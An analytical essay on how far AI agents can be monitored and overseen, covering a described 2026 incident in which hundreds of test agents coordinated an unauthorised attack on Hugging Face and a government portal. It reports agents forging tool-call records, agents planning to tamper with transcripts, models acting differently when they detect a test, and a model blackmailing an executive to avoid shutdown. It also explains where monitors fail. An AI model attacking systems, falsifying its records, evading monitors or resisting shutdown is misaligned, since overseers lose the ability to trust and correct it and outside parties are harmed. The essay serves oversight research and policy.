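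The news reached the agency's mailbox 84 days after the agent's first access. OpenAI found out at some point in August, between 44 and 74 days after that access, and then took between 10 and 40 days to tell anyone in Australia. OpenAI said it spent this second period "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, but a company can warn a victim before it has finished investigating.

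The portal refused the agent repeatedly before letting it in. A run of refusals followed by a success is easy to set an alert for, and Albanese wants investigators to find out why the government's systems missed the breach. Staff were also slow to deal with the warning when it came. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that they checked the mailbox once a day and that it tended to attract hoaxes. An email claiming that a rogue AI had broken into Medicare presumably looked like another hoax.

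| Link | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Mostly held | Held at OpenAI, since a later review found the activity |
| Alerting | Worked on 27 June and 5 July, then not until six days after the attack | Failed at both ends |
| Reading | Staff read the June alert and misjudged it | Nobody at OpenAI noticed until August |
| Reporting | Sightings in May and June hadn't reached the responsible leaders by early July | OpenAI took 10 to 40 days, and the agency five more |

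Better organisation and a modest budget would have fixed most of these problems. OpenAI already monitored its coding agents' reasoning and could have done the same for its cybersecurity tests. Someone could also have phoned in September.

### Seventy thousand messages

After 20 July, people still had to work out what the agents had done. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's premises. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents on the message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

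At one minute each, 70,000 items take about 1,170 hours. Three people working eight hours a day would need 49 days. In the six days they had, they could have given each item about seven seconds.

The messages were also the smaller part of the evidence, and they were hard to interpret without the agents' transcripts. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If they averaged two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read one and 130,000 hours, or about 65 working years, to read them all.

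Wijk and colleagues had AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and these often managed other agents. This used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free. At $100 an hour, human readers would have cost $13 million for the transcripts alone, so money clearly affects how much can be read.

The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the three investigators could check only parts of them. Some errors went unnoticed for a while. The agents tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which may have made the misconduct look more reasonable than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did analysis for the investigators, had also accounted for about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. The investigators saw no case of it lying to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed, and more analysis from the same model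 wouldn't settle that doubt.

The investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched their transcripts for the action that produced each one. From this, they estimated that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the message board's activity. This is good evidence that few participants were missing, but it doesn't show that anyone interpreted the messages correctly.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI analysis of more than 17,000 recorded events took hours instead of days, but the company first had to find a model that would do it. Commercial models refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and now advises others to have such a model ready in advance.

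### Harm that no single trace contains

A monitor reading the July transcripts one agent at a time would have found plenty of misconduct to flag, but it would have had trouble seeing that the agents were organised. For instance, some agents ran experiments to help the others, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own tasks. In its own trace, such an agent appears to have broken its test program and failed, but the messages show that another agent had recruited it. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that could be traced back to it.

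Harm can also occur when every step was allowed. For example, one of the 200 coding agents might copy the customer table to a test server to reproduce a fault, and another agent, working on a different task, might open that server to an outside contractor. Someone authorised each task, and each trace passes review, but the contractor can now read every customer's details. No monitor that reads traces one at a time can catch this, because each trace is indistinguishable from a harmless one.

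Within one company, spending more money can ease this limit. The 200 agents form 19,900 pairs, and 1,200 agents form 719,400, but the company doesn't have to compare every pair. It can group its records by the server or file the agents touched and have a monitor read each group together.

Monitoring gets harder when agents from different companies interact. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report prepared for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings: a single organisation governs all the agents, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet, where no central authority exists. Any one organisation has less control in each successive setting. A company can negotiate for access to a partner's traces, but on the open internet it may not know whom to ask.

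Reid and colleagues also warn that communication between agents may drift until people can't follow it. The July messages had drifted some way towards this, with long strings of capitals, task names and private abbreviations that were recognisably English but barely readable to an outsider. The Australian report offers a framework and a selection of risks, so it can't show how often any of these failures occur.

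### Harm outside the record

In mid-July, Hugging Face had a log of the attack but didn't know whose agents were behind it. OpenAI, which had the agents' transcripts, didn't know that they had attacked anyone. The companies connected the two records only when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. An agent's trace shows what it sent and received, but may not show the damage, which happens on someone else's machine. Services Australia, for example, has stated that the agent wrote files to an internal server, a claim still under investigation in late September.

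Other harm is spread too thinly for anyone to see in a single event, as with the vending machine's discounts. If a model that screens job applications rejects 52% of the applicants from one group and 50% of equally qualified applicants from another, no single rejection is recognisably wrong. An auditor would need about 9,800 decisions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

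A large employer can afford that, but the auditor also has to know which group each applicant belongs to. If the employer never asked, perhaps for good privacy reasons, the log doesn't contain that information, and more computing won't reliably supply it.

### Work that the overseer can't judge

An overseer with the complete record may still be unable to tell good work from bad. Reid and colleagues point out that agents do well at programming because a program can check the result and errors appear quickly. Legal work needs a qualified practitioner to check it, and a long-range plan has no known right answer to check it against.

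What a company can pay for to check an AI system's work depends on the task. For code, it can pay for more tests. For legal work, it can pay for a lawyer's time, and it will need a great deal of that time to check more than a sample. For a five-year plan, it can at most pay for a second opinion, which may well come from somebody with the same blind spots. By the time the results show whether the plan was good, the company will have carried out most of it.

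### Conduct that depends on who is watching

Testing before release relies on a model behaving the same way in use as in the test. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from those of real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Newer models are presumably better at making this distinction.

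A model's ability to recognise tests matters if it behaves differently when it recognises one. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) put models in an invented company where they could blackmail an executive who planned to shut them down. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the researchers sorted the runs by what the model wrote, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

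Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves 1% of the time otherwise. Testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.1%. If the model mistakes 10% of its real work for a test, its rate in use is 0.9%, nine times higher. Running more tests would make the 0.1% estimate more precise, but it would still be far below the rate in use.

A more recent measurement, of something slightly different, comes from the July attack. These agents knew they were in a test, and many wrote that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts for signs of cheating. In the data that Wijk and colleagues examined, at least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that an agent had falsified, so that the record showed something other than what it had run. The falsified calls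 that the investigators found were all small trials and easy to spot, but the investigators can't rule out subtler ones.

OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool calls affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two reports appear to conflict, though they may describe different runs, since OpenAI's remark comes in a discussion of training. Until someone explains the difference, an overseer would be unwise to assume that agents can't alter their own traces.

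The agents showed little interest in disguising their chain of thought, and one wrote that its thoughts weren't necessarily logged. Investigators could learn so much in large part because the agents were careless. That carelessness may not last, and models have also been writing down less recently. The agents had formed their idea of the scorer from a published paper about the test, and later models could read about chain-of-thought monitoring in the same way.

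Tests can also make a model look worse than it is in use. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. The rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with the software and instructions that customers get. The rate in one setting was therefore a very poor guide to the rate in the other, although the results are preliminary and come from the company with the most to gain from them. The drop was probably due more to the instructions than to the models recognising a test.

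Monitoring in real use avoids part of the difficulty because it observes the behaviour that matters rather than behaviour in tests. A model that behaves well whenever it detects an observer would be fairly safe under constant observation. The danger would come from any gaps it could identify, such as a kind of test that nobody monitors.

### Requirements that no record can settle

Even if the record is complete and accurate, and someone reads every line as soon as it is written, monitoring cannot check some requirements. Computer scientists have proved this in runtime verification, the study of how to check a running program against a formal requirement.

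*PSL Model Checking and Run-Time Verification via Testers* (Pnueli and Zaks, 2006) gave the basic definition of a monitorable requirement. The definition concerns a requirement on a whole run, which may never end, and the record of that run so far, *u*. The record settles the requirement if every possible continuation of *u* satisfies it, or if every possible continuation violates it. The requirement is *monitorable* after *u* if some finite sequence of further events would settle it.

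Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, build monitors that give one of three verdicts: true, false or inconclusive. They count a requirement as monitorable only if, after any finite record of events, further events could still lead to a verdict of true or false. With other requirements, the monitor can reach a point where it will stay inconclusive whatever happens next, and running it further is useless.

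| Requirement | Can a finite record confirm it? | Can a finite record refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never deletes the backup | No | Yes, when it deletes the backup |
| The agent eventually makes a backup | Yes, when it makes one | No |
| The agent eventually answers every request | No | No |
| The agent answers every request within ten minutes | No | Yes, when ten minutes pass without an answer |

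Monitoring can't show whether the agent meets the third requirement, that it eventually answers every request. If a customer made a request in January and has heard nothing by October, the agent hasn't violated the requirement, because it might still answer. Even if it has answered every request for a year, that doesn't confirm that it meets the requirement, because it might never answer the next one.

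Adding a deadline makes the requirement monitorable. If a request arrives at 14:00 and the agent hasn't answered by 14:10, the monitor reports a violation at 14:10. Rewriting the requirement this way takes almost no effort, whereas no budget would have made the original wording monitorable. However, it changes what the overseers require, since an answer at 14:11 breaks the new rule but not the old one, and someone has to decide that ten minutes is the right limit.

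For the first requirement, a monitor can detect that the agent has deleted the backup, but it can only ever confirm that the agent hasn't deleted it so far, not that it never will. If the deletion is permanent, detecting it afterwards is too late, so it is better to monitor an earlier step, with a rule such as "the agent never sends a deletion command without approval".

The limit these results describe applies mainly to services that may run indefinitely. When a coding agent finishes a task and stops, an overseer can check the record to see whether it answered every request.

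Other requirements concern several runs at once, so no single run is enough to check them. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2010) gave these requirements their name. One example is "the agent behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching". To check it, an overseer would have to compare a watched run with an unwatched one, but has no record of the unwatched one. The nearest substitute is to record a run in which the agent has no sign of being recorded, which becomes harder to arrange as models get better at recognising tests.

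### Is advanced AI unmonitorable?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who helped to devise the 0-to-5 scale of observability, makes a much more sweeping claim. In *On Monitorability of AI* (2024), he argues that people can't monitor advanced AI systems accurately enough to predict certain capabilities before they appear. Set out in steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Advanced models acquire capabilities that nobody designed, sometimes without much warning.
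2. To foresee such a capability, people would have to predict the system's behaviour or understand its workings.
3. They can't fully predict a system that is more capable than they are, because predicting all its choices would take equal capability.
4. They can't fully understand it, because a complete explanation would be too complex to follow and a simple one would leave things out.
5. Tests can't make up for this. They can show that a model has a capability, but not that it lacks one.
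6. Therefore, monitoring can't reliably reveal every dangerous capability in advance.

The July attack gives the first premise some support. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking someone without authorisation, and the company plainly hadn't expected its agents to organise themselves. But when OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model, it found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more as training went on, and that serious forms of unauthorised communication had risen sharply. Someone who plotted those rates at the time might have foreseen the problem. This doesn't refute the premise, because OpenAI had hindsight and knew what to look for, but it suggests that how suddenly a capability appears depends partly on whether anyone is measuring it.

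The third and fourth premises depend heavily on the word "fully". People don't need to predict all of a model's choices to forecast one kind of behaviour, and they can follow a trend without understanding what causes it. The fifth premise is right, but it holds for tests of almost anything. Together, the premises support the conclusion, as long as "reliably" and "every" are read strictly.

That conclusion is about predicting capabilities, which is much more demanding than detecting harmful acts in time. An overseer can notice that an agent has contacted an outside server without having foreseen that agents can escape from a test. In the July case, prediction failed, but a tool raised an alert two weeks before the attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion without knowing which model it was dealing with.

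A defender of the argument could answer that detection also depends on prediction, because people build monitors for the harms they can imagine. A system with unforeseen abilities might cause harm that nobody recognises, or disable the monitor. The falsified tool calls and stolen sensor credentials are early signs of how that might happen. This seems to me the better argument for pessimism about systems far more capable than today's, but it doesn't show that monitoring current ones is pointless.

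Partial detection can also be effective against attacks that take many steps. If an attack takes five steps and overseers have an independent 30% chance of noticing each one in time, they have an 83% chance of noticing at least one. The July attack took far more than five steps. As with repeated sampling, this holds only if the misses are independent, and agents that have learned to get past the monitor will tend to do so at every step. The July agents used the message board to share their method of falsifying records, and dozens of other agents adopted it.

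The value of partial detection also depends on the harm. Overseers who stop 60% of mistakes prevent 60% of the damage if the mistakes are equally damaging and recoverable. The 40% they miss matters far more when a single failure would be irreversible. In that case it is reasonable to want a warning before the capability exists, even if Yampolskiy is right that nobody can guarantee one.

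## What laws, standards and developers' commitments require

Lawmakers have written rules on monitoring, although how much it can achieve is still unsettled. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk systems. These are systems for certain listed uses, such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and systems that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. The Act divides the work between the deployer and the provider, the company that puts the system on the market.

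### A duty that comes in degrees

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and "duly monitor" it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
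- disregard, override or reverse an output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

Monitoring and stopping correspond to the two conditions for control in TS 8200. *Human Oversight*, a guide for engineers from aai-institute, likewise treats the overseer's ability to observe the system as the first of the article's obligations.

The oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so the amount of oversight required varies. Suppose an employer uses a program to rank job applications. If a recruiter reads every application and uses the ranking only to decide which to read first, an error does little harm, and a simple display may be enough. If the same program sends out rejection letters by itself, the employer needs some way to catch a wrongful rejection before somebody else gets the job.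 Article 14 requires more oversight in the second case, though the program is identical. It doesn't specify how much more, just as the 0-to-5 scores for observability give an order but not the size of the differences.

The article's one numerical requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. As with two automated monitors, the second checker helps only if the two don't make the same mistakes, so their independence matters at least as much as their number. EU or national law can waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are presumably among the main uses of such systems.

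### Logs and monitoring after sale

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It lists three purposes for these logs: identifying risks and substantial changes, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and supporting the deployer's own monitoring. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the times of each use and the identity of the people who checked the result. Providers of other high-risk systems have to work out which events serve the three purposes. The article doesn't mention the details that mattered in the storage agent case, such as the arguments of a tool call or the credential it used.

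*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors don't satisfy Article 12 where people and AI work together, because they leave out how people delegate work and exercise oversight. A court might read Article 12 less strictly, but the omission matters in practice. A log showing that a recruiter confirmed 200 rejections in ten minutes reveals more about the oversight than any record of the AI system's scores.

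Providers and deployers must both keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19 of the AI Act sets this rule for providers, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same rule for deployers.

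Six months of logs may be too few to detect a small bias. In the earlier example of a model that rejects 52% of one group and 50% of another, an auditor needed about 9,800 decisions from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An employer with 1,000 applicants a month from each group would take almost ten months to log that many. With six months of logs, the chance falls to about 59%. A regulator could argue that a suitable period for such a tool is longer than the minimum, but the Act doesn't settle the question.

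The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amendment better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, makes it easier to obtain the data that such an audit needs on which groups applicants belong to. It allows providers and deployers to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Deployers don't have to use this permission, so it doesn't oblige an employer to look for bias.

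Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions, so those instructions determine much of what a deployer looks for. A provider has some incentive to call for little monitoring, since a tool that needs many reviewers is harder to sell. If deployers have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.

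Article 72 requires the provider to keep monitoring its system after the sale. The Act's definition of this monitoring covers everything providers do to collect and review experience from the use of their systems (quoted in aai-institute's *Record Keeping*). The Act originally let the European Commission impose a common template for the monitoring plan. The Omnibus removes that power and requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Providers can fit the plan to their own organisation, but regulators may find the plans harder to compare.

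### Later dates and late standards

The Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26.

| Kind of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Regulated products and their safety components (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review confirms that AI for employment is among the listed uses, so a hiring tool has until December 2027 to comply. A tool that reaches the market before then may be exempt for much longer, because under the European Union's Omnibus the duties apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. The exemption also covers new copies of the same type and model, but it ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. Suppliers update AI products often, so much may depend on which updates count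 as significant.

On a literal reading, Article 72 has applied since August 2026, because the Omnibus postpones three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems and Article 72 is in a different chapter. But those sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so Article 72 seems to have nothing to apply to until they take effect.

Lawmakers delayed the duties partly because the European standards weren't ready. Once the EU has published a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, regulators presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. The Omnibus, adopted in July 2026, still described the standards for high-risk systems as delayed, and logging and human oversight are among the requirements those standards are meant to cover. In the meantime, providers have to work out for themselves how to "duly monitor" a system. Some national guidance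 exists. For example, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a *Human Oversight Guideline* based on the 2024 text of the Act.

Even after standards are published, they may not settle the hardest questions. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says it is hard to define when oversight is effective, when overseers recognise their own automation bias, or when they understand a system's limits well enough. It says tests for these are likely to be complex.

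### One hiring tool

Suppose a company sells a tool that scores job applications and rejects the weakest. An employer uses it on 500 applications a day, and it rejects 400 of them. Once the duties apply, they divide as follows.

| | The provider must | The employer must | The Act doesn't specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Build an interface through which people can detect anomalies and interpret scores | Assign people with competence, training, authority and support | What share of the errors they must catch, or how many applications one person may cover |
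| Stopping | Provide a stop button or a similar procedure | Suspend the tool if it seems to present a risk | How soon anyone must notice the risk |
| Logs | Make the tool record events automatically | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Which events a hiring tool must record |
| After sale | Collect and review experience from use | Pass relevant findings to the provider | How often to review anything |

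The employer must also tell applicants that it uses the tool.

If a recruiter needs three minutes to judge whether a rejection was fair, reviewing all 400 takes 20 hours a day. One employer might assign three people to this work, while another gives one person an hour a day, or nine seconds per rejection. Both could produce the evidence that the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommends in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*: a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a trigger for intervention, an escalation route, and a record of what happens when the tool behaves abnormally.

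A regulator could object that nine seconds isn't effective oversight, or that the reviewer lacks the "necessary support" that Article 26 requires. But the Act sets no minimum hit rate, no limit on detection delay and no ratio of people to applications, so the regulator would have no figure to cite against the employer.

The Act's requirements for the tool itself are stricter. The provider must test it against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, and state its accuracy in the instructions for use. The employer therefore learns how often the tool makes mistakes, but not how often a recruiter using it notices those mistakes.

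### Agents that aren't high-risk

Most of these duties don't apply to the company with 200 coding agents. Gardhouse and colleagues find that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk. Software development isn't one of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, so Articles 14 and 26 probably don't apply to the company, even if one of its agents can delete a customer's database. Both articles would apply to an agent that screened job applicants, though its worst single mistake might do less damage than a coding agent's.

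The developer of the model behind the agents may have separate duties if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that the oversight provisions would work well for agents, because companies build agents to operate largely without people. In their view, the Act rests on the assumption that a system has clear boundaries and fairly stable risks once it is in use. Neither was true of the agents that built a message board and attacked Hugging Face in July.

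### The American inventory of problems

In the United States, NIST AI 800-4, a March 2026 report by Rao and colleagues, documents problems with monitoring but sets no requirements. The researchers started with 23 papers and followed up citations and suggestions until they had 87. About 200 outside experts attended their three workshops, along with specialists from more than ten federal agencies. They then sorted what people had said and written by theme. This method can show which problems practitioners raise, but not how common or serious each problem is.

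The six categories of monitoring each come with a question:

- *Functionality*: does the system still work as intended?
- *Operations*: does its infrastructure provide consistent service?
- *Human factors*: is it transparent to people, and is its output good?
- *Security*: can it withstand attacks and misuse?
- *Compliance*: does it follow the relevant rules?
- *Large-scale impacts*: does it promote human flourishing?

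A company can do well in one category and badly in another. The hiring tool might run without interruption for a year while its scores drift.

NIST's own summary, *New Report*, identifies the main difficulties. Organisations lack trusted guidelines for methods and tools, and they share little information about incidents. Their logs are scattered across distributed infrastructure. They struggle to expand human monitoring as fast as they roll out new systems, and to hire and train qualified people. How often to monitor and how to combine automated monitoring with human checks are open questions. The AI Act does not settle them either, and an employer could not get the missing numbers from NIST.

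### What OpenAI has promised

Since the summer's incidents, OpenAI has aimed to monitor the chain of thought on all workloads in which a model is connected to tools. It plans to run a check at least every 30 minutes, which would limit the delay in detecting problems. The AI Act sets no such limit. OpenAI chose the 30-minute figure itself and can change it.

In September 2026, OpenAI also proposed that safety cases should cover monitoring. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A convincing case for monitoring would have to show what share of the activity the monitors read, how much of the harmful activity they catch, how quickly an alert reaches someone, and whether that person can still prevent the harm. The July attack would have revealed the weakness of a safety case that omitted the last two points, since staff had received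 an alert in June and let the test continue.

Outsiders can check very little of this. A coverage figure depends on what the company counts, and OpenAI's figure from March left out cybersecurity tests like those behind the July attack. A claim to cover "all" workloads is hard to assess without an independently verified list of them. Outsiders also can't see how many alerts staff dismiss. The researchers from METR and Redwood Research could examine the July transcripts only because OpenAI gave them access after the attack.

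Monitors inside a product are easier to check. Any Claude Code subscriber can set up a disposable environment, have the agent attempt dangerous commands, and count how many auto mode blocks. An independent auditor with access to a developer's internal systems could run the same test there. If the auditor planted 59 harmful actions and the monitor flagged them all, the auditor could be 95% confident that the monitor catches more than 95% of actions of that kind. The auditor could also time each alert and see whether anyone responded. This would test the promises about both coverage and delay, but only for the kinds of harm planted.

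### The case against mandatory oversight

Some critics think that requiring human oversight can do harm. Ben Green made the best-known version of this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people often can't do the supervising that such policies assign to them, and that the policies then legitimise systems that nobody is really supervising. An official can defend a faulty system by pointing to the person assigned to oversee it, and can blame that person when it fails.

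Gaube and colleagues favour oversight but acknowledge, citing Green, that it may sometimes be humanly impossible. They also warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means, which is roughly the position of the recruiter with nine seconds for each rejection.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and objects that there is no evidence that oversight works. That is too strong as a general claim, because operators in a well-designed control room usually respond correctly to an alarm. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands, so oversight could succeed or fail under a law that only requires a person to be present.

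Defenders of mandatory oversight can reply that the problem is vague duties, and that lawmakers could instead require a tested level of performance. For example, a law might require the employer to mix 100 applications that deserved an interview into the rejections each quarter, and require reviewers to overturn at least 80 of those rejections within a day. The pass mark would need to allow for chance, because a team whose true hit rate was exactly 80% would fall short of 80 in over 40% of quarters. With a pass mark of 73, it would fail only about once in 30 quarters.

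Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to test whether a high-risk system meets the requirements in that section of the Act, using thresholds they have defined in advance. Those requirements include Article 14, which covers human oversight. A regulator could therefore argue that providers must test whether people can oversee their systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* suggests that such tests would be hard to design. The provider would also choose its own threshold, and for a hiring system, the people in its tests wouldn't be the employer's recruiters.

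Testing performance also has problems. Somebody has to decide which applicants deserved an interview, and recruiters disagree about that. Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted applications. If lawmakers set the pass mark too low, a poor arrangement gets a certificate.

Like the defenders, Green wants agencies to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt a system. They could still disagree about what should happen after a failed test. If the reviewers can't reach the pass mark with any number of staff the employer can afford, the employer should have to stop using the tool or let it do less without a person. A law that let the employer file the result and keep using the tool as before would give the tool the unearned legitimacy that Green objects to.
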